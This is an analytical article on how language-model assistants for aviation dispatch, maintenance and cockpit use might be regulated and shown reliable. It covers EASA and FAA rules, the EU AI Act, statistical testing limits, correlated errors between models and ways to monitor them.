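Suppose a jet's flight manual gives a landing distance of 1,200 metres, rain is forecast, and someone asks a language model how much runway a US airline would need at the destination. The model divides 1,200 by 0.6 and answers 2,000 metres. The correct answer is 2,300 metres, because a wet runway requires an extra 15 percent. If the destination is Melbourne during the night works, when 2,089 metres are available, the flight would appear legal although it is prohibited.

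| | Study aid | Dispatch tool | Cockpit display |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A trainee dispatcher | A dispatcher planning tonight's flight | The crew on approach |
| Likely class | No safety effect | Minor or major | Major to catastrophic |
| Main responsibility | The school and the student | The airline, under the regulator's supervision | The manufacturer, which needs the regulator's approval |
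| Evidence | No aircraft-equipment standard applies | Current data, checks against the flight manual, and procedures for staff | A safety assessment, software at level C to A, and controlled data |

The trainee might lose a mark, and an instructor can explain the wet-runway rule. No aircraft depends on the answer, so the error would be rated "no safety effect" under the classes used for aircraft equipment. That rating doesn't count the harm the error could cause if the trainee remembers the wrong rule and uses it years later.

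In the dispatch office, the same answer could send a flight to a runway that is legally too short. The available length is 1.74 times the flight manual's distance (2,089 ÷ 1,200), when it should be at least 1.92 times. The aircraft would probably still stop, but with less room for a late touchdown or poor braking. It is a matter of judgement whether that loss of margin is slight or significant. The dispatch tool isn't aircraft equipment, so the airline wouldn't have to meet a limit of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ for it, but the classes are still a sensible way to decide how much checking it needs. The crew should also reassess the landing before they arrive, which would be a safeguard if they used the flight manual's data and not the same model.

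Suppose a manufacturer builds a language model into the cockpit, and the display wrongly shows the crew that the runway is long enough. The crew has minutes to notice the error and may have no reason to suspect one. The assessor can't classify the error's severity from this flight alone, because the same display would also be used for shorter runways, including some that end at water or a steep drop. If the worst credible result were a serious overrun, the classification could be hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic classification would also rule out any design in which the model's answer alone could cause the accident.

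The crew needs the answer only for the landing, and in such cases the FAA applies the limit to each flight instead of averaging the risk over flight hours. For a hazardous failure, the limit is about one in 10 million landings. A model that got 2 percent of these answers wrong would exceed that limit by a factor of 200,000 if nothing else caught the errors.

The same model could be used in all three places. A dispatcher who consults the study aid during a busy night shift is using it as a dispatch tool, probably without the current-data checks and procedures that the airline would require for one.

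## The rules being written for AI

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data, which older software standards handle badly, but leave language models for later. Until then, a company that wants to sell a language-model assistant to mechanics has to work from existing aviation rules, the EU AI Act, which mostly applies to aviation indirectly, and drafts and advice from regulators.

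### How the AI Act applies to aviation

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in many industries, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems that are "safety components". The requirements mostly don't bind manufacturers or airlines directly.

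Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The amendments that set this date also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The later date matters most in industries where the Act applies directly, such as medical devices. In aviation, the requirements will reach a manufacturer or an airline only when the Commission puts them into aviation rules, and the amendments set no deadline for that. The Commission can also adapt the requirements to aviation, since it only has to take them into account.

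The original Article 108 covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The July amendments extended the Commission's instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Future rules for an airline's dispatch tools could therefore also reflect the AI Act.

Much depends on what counts as a safety component, which is defined as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The amendments exclude AI used only for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier might call a maintenance assistant "user assistance", but a wrong torque figure could leave a part loose in flight. However, the definition refers to a component of a product or of an AI system, and it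 isn't obvious that a program on a mechanic's tablet is a component of the aircraft.

The Act may also do less in aviation to help companies that build on someone else's model. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. But Article 108 refers only to the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, so the Commission doesn't have to include Article 25's requirement in aviation rules. The Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to describe their training data to companies that build on them, but a description wouldn't let an applicant check the data.

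### EASA's proposal and its limits

EASA describes its proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work included the first proposal but not the second. Without the second, a maintenance organisation can't tell from the rules that apply to it which parts of the framework it would have to follow.

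The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs with the runway marked. In unsupervised learning, it finds patterns in data without those labels, such as a group of unusual engine readings. EASA plans to extend the framework later to other techniques, including generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

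Language models combine several of these techniques because developers usually follow pretraining with training on example answers and reinforcement learning. A supplier might argue that some of this training is supervised, but EASA has put all generative AI in the later group.

EASA has set two other limits, which it explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It will at first restrict how critical an AI system's function can be, and it won't allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in service. Any update to a model must go through a controlled and documented change process. A language model with fixed weights would satisfy the ban on learning, but an online chatbot that its supplier updates without notice would break the rule on updates. Loading a new manual into a retrieval system changes its answers without any learning, so an operator would need to control the documents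 as carefully as the model.

These ideas come from a series of EASA concept papers. The agency published its first guidance, for AI that assists people, in 2021 (Aviation Today, 2021). Issue 02, published in March 2024, added AI that works in a team with people. EASA groups language models with "hybrid AI", which combines different approaches, and postpones them to later issues. One example application in Issue 02 is a system that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, the kind of fact that ChatGPT got wrong for Cade Halle.

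Issue 02 isn't binding, and EASA says it isn't yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can refer to it when certifying a particular product, so a manufacturer might have to address the paper's objectives before they become general rules.

EASA (2026) published the next version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, where a person may not be present. EASA's announcement doesn't mention language models, but the agency listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September.

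### Four levels of AI

EASA classifies AI into levels by how it shares work and decisions with people. It presented a paper summarising the levels at a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators in Kuala Lumpur (EASA, 2026). The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts old records for an archive |
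| 1 | Helps a person find information, analyse it or decide | Answers a mechanic's question about a manual |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Orders a part and schedules the job while a planner supervises |
| 3 | Works with little or no human involvement at the time | Decides by itself that an inspection can wait |

Most current assistants would be Level 1. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035. He advises training organisations to start with Level 1.

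A language model can change level without any change to the model itself. An airline might introduce an assistant that only answers questions, then give it access to the parts system so it can place orders. That access would move the assistant from Level 1 to Level 2. An approval would therefore need to list both the model's version and the tools it can use.

The levels don't measure how much harm an error could do. A Level 1 assistant that gives the wrong torque for an engine bolt is more dangerous than a Level 2 assistant that orders too many gloves. EASA treats safety impact as a separate criterion, as it does for conventional systems. A mechanic who accepts every answer without checking gives a Level 1 assistant more authority than its classification suggests.

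### Learning assurance for a model that someone else trained

Nobody can trace each of a model's weights to a requirement, as engineers do with conventional code. EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which looks for errors in the data and training as well as in the finished system. One of the examples in Issue 02 is a camera-based landing aid studied with Daedalean. For a system like that, the work might go as follows:

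1. Define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system must work, such as daylight, paved runways and a minimum visibility.
2. Collect images that represent those conditions, record where they came from and check that the runway markings on them are correct.
3. Divide the images into independent sets for training, for adjusting the model and for the final test.
4. Train the model and fix its weights.
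5. Test it on images it has never seen, including some with glare or dirt on the lens.
6. Monitor it in service for worse performance and for conditions outside its domain.

A company that builds an assistant on a general-purpose language model has trouble with the first three steps. The supplier chose the training text, which is too large for the company to check even if it had access. The company couldn't show that the text represented current maintenance practice, or that the supplier had removed superseded manuals. It could train the model further on its own manuals, but this wouldn't reliably remove what the model had already learned.

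The company also couldn't prove that its test was independent of the training data. Brooker and Hughes had the same problem with *Pre-Flight*. Even if the company wrote new questions and kept them secret, the manuals they were based on might still be in the training data.

The operational domain is harder to define for a system that answers questions than for one that uses a camera. Engineers can measure the angle of the sun and the distance to a runway, then check whether their images cover the whole range. Questions have no similar scale. Suppose a 400-page manual contains ten facts per page, and mechanics might ask for each fact in 20 ways. That makes 80,000 possible questions, before counting those that combine several facts or contain a mistake. A company could test only a small sample of them.

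EASA applies the term "operational domain" to the whole system, and "operational design domain" to the part that learns. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining both, because it finds that developers have no further guidance on how to do so. The paper was submitted on the day EASA published NPA 2025-07, so that finding may not take the NPA into account.

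For a maintenance assistant, ordinary software could enforce part of the boundary by requiring the aircraft's registration before the mechanic asks anything and searching only the manuals for that aircraft. These checks would be less effective for a question such as "can I use a thicker washer here?", which is about the right aircraft and the right part but may not be answered in the manual. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in Halldale's article that AI may invent a solution at the limits of its domain without telling the user. A camera system can fail in a similar way, but a separate light sensor could at least detect that it was too dark.

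To make up for the missing evidence, the company could negotiate access to the supplier's records or have an independent assessor examine them under a confidentiality agreement. EASA's September paper seems to allow for such an assessor, since it suggests that regulators ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. The company could also limit what the model does, for example by having it select a passage that ordinary software then displays unchanged. Testing the finished system more heavily would help, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself because, according to EASA, the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

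EASA's September paper describes no way for a supplier to provide weaker evidence on the grounds that its assistant makes maintenance safer overall. An assistant could have that effect if, for instance, it found pages in the manual within seconds, so that mechanics opened the manual more often and avoided more errors than the assistant caused. EASA accepts that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, but it also says that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations.

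### When someone has to qualify an AI tool

The same paper gives more practical advice on AI tools used by approved organisations, such as maintenance companies. If a tool's output is fully and independently verified, the tool may not need qualification. If the output is used in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This closely resembles the test in DO-330, but EASA suggests applying it to AI tools well beyond software development.

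"Fully" is a demanding condition. A supervisor who checked one answer in ten could estimate how often the assistant was wrong, but the other nine would still reach the aircraft unchecked. "Independently" presumably rules out asking the same model to confirm its answer, and it should also rule out checking the answer only against the page the assistant chose to open.

EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking applicants whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Evidence on automation bias supports this. Participants in Froma and colleagues' flight-manual experiment mostly relied on the chatbot alone, even though the manual was beside it. The participants weren't mechanics, but a company that promises full verification should have to show that its own staff do better.

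Fully verifying an assistant's output uses up some of the time the assistant saves. The loss is smallest for a tool that finds the right page, since the mechanic has to read that page anyway. For a tool that summarizes five documents, checking every statement could take almost as long as reading the documents.

### The American route

The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards, because the first kind is easier to assess. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and working within aviation's existing approval system and industry standards. It also advises against treating AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan for the FAA's work and doesn't create requirements for airlines or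 repair stations.

The FAA has set more specific rules for its own staff. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) prohibited employees and contractors from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. It also required people to review all AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness. An inspector could use approved software to help draft a letter to a repair station, but would have to support any finding with the regulation and the facts. The notice warned that language models often give no indication that an answer is inaccurate.

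The notice was an interim policy that the FAA planned to revise every year until it had a more comprehensive one. It had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026, so any restriction on FAA staff after that date would have to come from a later document. The notice never applied to airlines, but its rule on citations would suit them well, because a chatbot can be useful for finding a regulation even when its answer is a poor substitute for the text.

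The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint AI standard, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324, that could eventually connect the American and European routes. The FAA and EASA already accept the same standard for conventional aircraft software, DO-178C, so a manufacturer can prepare much of its evidence once for both regulators. In March 2024, EASA described the AI standard as still in progress, and its September 2026 paper doesn't mention it. Even when finished, the standard would help applicants only after a regulator accepted it as a way to meet the rules.

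### One maintenance assistant, two routes

Ha and colleagues built an assistant for the Cessna 172 that searches the maintenance manual and writes an answer. A European maintenance organisation and an American repair station might both want their mechanics to use a similar assistant.

Lufthansa Group has investigated a similar idea, a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, as EASA (2025) reported from its AI conference that August. The work took place under an Innovation Partnership Contract, an arrangement for exploring real applications with the agency. Such a contract lets both sides learn what evidence is possible, but it isn't approval.

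The organisations' legal duties today come mostly from maintenance rules that don't mention AI. The European one must also comply with Article 4 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The July amendments clarified that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

| Document | Status | Effect on the assistant |
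|---|---|---|
| EU and US maintenance rules | Binding | Mechanics must work from current manuals or other acceptable data |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding in the EU | The organisation must support staff training in AI |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on the Commission | None until the Commission writes new aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | None yet, and it leaves out generative AI |
| EASA concept papers | Guidance (Issue 02) and draft guidance (Issue 03) | A guide to the evidence EASA may want later |
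| EASA's test for tools | Advice | Qualification unless people fully and independently verify the answers |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No direct requirements |
| FAA notice on generative AI | Internal policy, due to lapse in March 2026 | None, since it covered only FAA staff and contractors |

Suppose a mechanic asks the assistant how to remove the antenna and receives the five-step procedure that leaves out turning off the master switch. If she uses the answer only to find the right part of the manual, then reads the whole procedure there, she will see the missing step. Under EASA's test, an assistant used this way might not need qualification. An American mechanic could use it the same way and still follow the maintenance rules, because he would be working from the manual.

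If the mechanics follow the written answer instead, EASA's advice would call for qualification. EASA's current proposal has no method for generative AI, so the European organisation would have to agree on one with its regulator. The American repair station wouldn't need qualification, but it would still have to show that the work followed the current manual or another acceptable method. Work that followed an answer with a missing step would fail that requirement, even if nobody got hurt.

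Lufthansa Industry Solutions had the testing company TÜV SÜD and the firm Calvin Risk assess its AI Maintenance Assistant against the AI Act, according to Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?*. An assessment like that could help a supplier document its system, but neither it nor a certificate of compliance could show that a particular mechanic had checked an answer against the manual in force.

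The organisations could collect that evidence themselves by recording whether mechanics open the relevant manual page, independently of the assistant, before signing off a job. If mechanics did so on only 60 percent of jobs, the answers would not be fully verified, and the assistant would need qualification under EASA's test. A figure of 100 percent would be encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a mechanic could open the page without reading it.

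## How much evidence would show that a model is reliable enough

An assistant's mistakes matter much less if mechanics always read the manual page before they act. If they act on its answers without checking, somebody has to show that wrong answers are rare enough. The number of test questions needed to show this grows quickly as the permitted error rate falls.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting any question wrong, and each test question is an independent trial drawn from the questions people really ask. The chance that it gets n questions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians usually look for the value at which a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

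(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials with no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A model with a perfect score on the 300 *Pre-Flight* questions would therefore have shown only that its error rate on such questions was below about 1 percent. (GPT-5.5 got 52 of them wrong.)

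The same rule gives the test size needed for a chosen error rate. The figures in the last column are based on an expert taking ten minutes to check each answer against the documents and working 1,800 hours a year.

| Error rate to show | Error-free trials | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 50 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 28 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 28,000 years |

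If a model makes one error in n trials, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate of 10⁻³ would take about 4,700 questions instead of 3,000. Even a model with a true error rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the target, would fail the 3,000-question test about 26 percent of the time by making at least one error. The supplier couldn't just correct that error and rerun the same questions, because the developers would then have adjusted the model to the test.

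### From questions to flight hours

These rates are measured in errors per question, but aviation's limits for equipment are measured in failures per flight hour. Comparing them requires knowing how many questions people ask the model per flight hour and what happens after a wrong answer.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the basic conversion from failures per input to failures per hour. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). When this chance is small, it is close to K × p × t, so the failure rate per hour is about K × p. A flight-control computer that reads its inputs ten times a second does so 360,000 times in ten hours. To keep its probability of failure over those ten hours below 10⁻⁹, it can fail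 on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs.

People ask a dispatch assistant far fewer questions than that. Counted per flight hour, the earlier formula for uncaught errors becomes:

Dangerous uncaught errors per flight hour = questions per flight hour × error rate × share of errors that are dangerous × share not caught

Suppose dispatchers ask four questions about each flight and the average flight lasts two hours, so they ask two questions per flight hour. Suppose 5 percent of wrong answers could cause a major failure, meaning a significant loss of safety margin, and staff catch 90 percent of those answers.

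| Error rate per question | Dangerous uncaught errors per flight hour |
|---|---|
| 17.3% (GPT-5.5's rate on *Pre-Flight*) | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ |

The FAA's limit for major failures of aircraft equipment, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, can serve as a benchmark. A model that is right 98 percent of the time exceeds this limit by a factor of 20. Accuracy of 99.9 percent would just meet it, and showing that a model is this accurate would take 3,000 questions answered without an error. If the errors could cause a hazardous failure, the limit would be 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and the test would need 300,000 questions answered without an error.

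The required test size depends heavily on the assumed shares. If staff missed 65 percent of dangerous errors, as Skitka's students did with false instructions, the model could be wrong only 0.015 percent of the time, and the test would grow to about 19,500 questions. The airline could avoid guessing that 5 percent of errors are dangerous by counting only dangerous errors. But it would then need 60,000 questions without a dangerous error, because the permitted rate of such errors would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per question.

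### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing can't show that software meets the failure rates aviation requires of its most critical systems. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too few for a confident estimate of the rate.

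Engineers had hoped to shorten this testing by fixing each bug as they found it, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, which is not guaranteed, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running.

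Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in the same year. Suppose assessors initially treat all values of a system's failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half. A year without failure would therefore give them good reason to expect some more months without one, but little reason to expect a thousand years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

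A dispatch assistant needs fewer tests than a flight-control computer to support the same hourly failure rate, because it receives fewer inputs per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to meet a requirement that would take 114,000 years with ten copies of a fast system. They add that someone must also check each answer, which can take much longer than producing it. For a language model, checking would take most of the time. A computer could put 300,000 questions to a model in days, but experts would need 28 working years to check the answers.

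Software can check a model's answers when a database already holds the right ones, as it might for runway lengths, but it can't easily check an answer about how a maintenance rule applies to an unusual repair.

### Why the rule of three flatters a language model

The rule assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Suppose an airline asks a model 3,000 questions and gets no wrong answers, but only 30 of the questions concern runways with works in progress. The upper bound on the error rate for those questions is about 10 percent, not 0.1 percent. To show 0.1 percent for runway works, the airline would need to ask 3,000 questions about them and again get no wrong answers.

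The form of the question also matters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave models the same graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91 to 77 percent. A perfect multiple-choice score would therefore be weaker evidence of a chatbot's reliability than the rule of three suggests, since chatbot users type their own questions without answer options.

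Test writers can produce more questions cheaply by rewording the ones they have. Rewording is worth testing, because a model may answer one version correctly and another wrongly. But ten versions of a question about one fact aren't ten independent trials. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each of n questions belongs to a group of m similar ones, and r is the correlation between errors within a group, the test is worth about

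n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent questions. With 300 facts, ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 questions are worth about 545, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of 0.55 percent. If a model that got one wording wrong always got the other nine wrong, the test would be worth only 300 questions.

The way testers run questions can link a model's errors, even when the questions are unrelated. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable links between one model's errors when each answer was drawn independently. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) or worked examples in the prompt. An airline should therefore test with the prompt it will actually use, and treat any later change to that prompt as one that could affect many answers at once.

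An update can make a model's test results obsolete, because the new version may be less consistent than the old one. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated cockpit, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 succeeded in all three of its runs on 41.1 percent of the tasks, but its successor, GLM-5.2, did so on only 20.5 percent.

### Having several models vote

Voting among models could reach a low error rate without a huge test, but the airline would need to show that the models' errors are independent. If three models each get 2 percent of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on about 0.12 percent of questions (3 × 0.02² − 2 × 0.02³). The airline would then need to test each model only enough to establish the 2 percent rate, and could calculate the combined error rate from that.

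*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on conventional software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

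Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

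Voting would still have made the software roughly 19 times more reliable. Based on the counts of joint failures, a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 times for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the software's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

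Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result, and they explain why more experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently. Suppose single programs fail once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts, but a tester who ran the programs for 100 years would probably never see one. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that a single program's failures are rare enough.

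Different language models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random choices. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

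That vote did badly partly because it included weaker models, which can outvote a stronger one. Chen found the same for groups of three, whose vote on a hard test was on average ten points less accurate than the best of the three. But when the models were about equally good, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points, so choosing the members carefully can produce a small gain. It can't help when every model is wrong, and all 67 models in Chen's largest test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

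A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much a second model might miss. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The measured correlations averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These figures come from signals inside the models, but written answers were also correlated. If each model accepted 2 percent of false statements, two independent models would both accept 0.04 percent. With a correlation of 0.26, both would accept 0.55 percent, so the second model would accept more than a quarter of the false statements that the first one accepted. Two models from the same family would both accept 0.75 percent, so choosing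 the second from another family would help only slightly. The tested models had error rates above 2 percent, and the correlation might differ in better models.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers to each question from several older models. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

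Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement because it proves that at least one answer is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. A dispatch assistant could show no answer when two models disagree and refer the dispatcher to the notice. This would catch some errors with little effort, but the airline would still have to measure how many errors get through when the models agree.

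### Ways to need less proof

An airline can avoid some of this testing by limiting the model to a narrow set of questions. Suppose an assistant only gives declared distances, and the airline serves 100 airports, each with four runway directions and four declared distances per direction. Software could check the assistant's answers for all 1,600 distances every night, so the airline would not have to estimate an error rate from a sample. It would still have to show that the assistant answers correctly across the many ways dispatchers word their questions, and that it declines questions outside its subject. If the assistant declined 3,000 varied out-of-scope questions without a mistake, the rule of three would put the rate at which it answers such questions below 0.1 percent.

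If the model only finds the approved text and conventional software displays it, the airline must show that the tool returns the right passage, from the revision in force, with all its conditions, and that users notice when the passage is wrong. Whether users notice errors can matter more than how often the tool makes them. Suppose the tool fails on 7 percent of searches, but staff notice 99 percent of the failures because the page is plainly about something else. With the earlier assumptions, this gives 7 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous uncaught errors per flight hour. A tool that wrote its own answers and was wrong only 2 percent of the time gave 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times as many. The 99 percent is a guess, though, and would probably be too high if the tool returned an old revision of the right page.

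An airline can run the model in shadow, which means that staff work as before while the model answers the same questions and nobody acts on its answers. This tests the model on realistic questions without risk to flights. If staff ask 200 safety questions a day, collecting 3,000 takes 15 days. Collecting 300,000 takes more than four years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Shadow operation can therefore support a claim of about one error in 1,000, if the period includes enough rare cases such as runway works.

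The airline also needs a reliable way to mark the answers. If it compares them only with what staff did, it will miss every error that the model and staff share. For example, a model that gave 3,657 metres at Melbourne would have matched both crews' figure. Experts therefore have to check all the disagreements, and a random sample of the agreements, against the documents. Because nobody relies on the model during the trial, the results can't show how carefully staff will check its answers later.

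Once the assistant is in use, the airline has to show that its monitoring would detect a rise in errors, and how soon. Suppose experts check 50 random answers a day and an update raises the error rate from 0.1 to 2 percent. They would have a 95 percent chance of finding an error within three days (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). By then staff would have received about 12 wrong answers to safety questions. A rise to 0.3 percent would be much harder to detect, because the experts would find an error about once a week instead of once every 20 days. Monitoring can limit the damage from a bad update, but it is too slow to replace testing before the update. The airline also needs a way to withdraw the assistant quickly and trace who received a wrong answer.

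Some monitoring doesn't need experts. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking models about pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which is true. An airline might use "runway 34 has more than 3,000 metres available at 22:40" and "runway 34 has 3,000 metres or less available at 22:40". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and software can count it without knowing the runway's length. The count is only a minimum, because the method can't distinguish models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one from models that are right.

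Finally, the airline can argue that the whole system is safe even if the model is sometimes wrong. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood study two-channel designs in which one channel is built to be highly reliable, and avoid having to measure how far the channels' failures depend on each other. Similarly, a runway assistant could be paired with a small conventional program that compares the runway length in every take-off calculation with the length in the current notice's coded fields, and blocks any calculation that uses too much runway. An error would get past only if the model was wrong and the program missed it. That can't happen more often than the program misses errors, however their failures are correlated.

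The argument then depends on the small program, which engineers can specify, review and test with existing methods. They must show that the notice reaches the program in time, that the program reads the fields correctly, and that no wrong length can enter the calculation by another route. At Melbourne, such a program would have blocked both crews' calculations. It would not stop a wrong radio frequency or a missing step in a maintenance procedure, so each kind of dangerous error needs its own barrier or its own evidence.

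### People make mistakes too

Someone could reasonably object that a model should only have to do better than the people who do the job now. Dispatchers misread notices and mechanics skip steps, and no regulator asks them to answer 300,000 questions without an error. If regulators demanded much more of a model, they might keep out a tool that would prevent accidents.

An airline could also meet this standard. If people get 1 percent of questions wrong and a model gets half a percent wrong, a test with about 4,700 questions for each would have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference. Finding out how often people are wrong is the hard part, since even *Pre-Flight*'s human score comes from volunteers at a trade show. People and models would have to answer the same realistic questions, with the documents and time that dispatchers normally have.

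A model can have a lower average error rate than dispatchers and still may not be reliable enough, because everyone who relies on the same summary shares its errors. If 1,000 dispatchers each had a 1 percent chance of misreading a notice, about ten would get it wrong, and the others could alert them. If they all read one model's summary instead, and the model misread one notice in 200, the average would fall to five wrong readers per notice, but whenever the summary was wrong, all 1,000 would be misled and none could alert the others.

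Using different suppliers would only partly reduce this problem, because 20 airlines with 20 models would not get 20 independent readings of a notice. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews, whereas fully random selection would leave out 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap.

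When answers are easy to get, people tend to ask more questions. If a model halves the error rate but staff ask it five times as many questions, they will get two and a half times as many wrong answers. Part of that increase may be harmless or even an improvement, because staff might previously have guessed instead of asking.

Accountability also differs. After a mistake, the FAA can suspend a dispatcher's certificate, and the airline can ask her what she read and retrain her. A model has no certificate to suspend, and the explanation it writes may not describe the real cause of its answer. The airline remains responsible but may depend on a supplier to find the fault. But a correction to a model can reach every user overnight, while other dispatchers may never hear what one learned from a mistake. This is an advantage only if the supplier tests the correction and doesn't introduce new errors.

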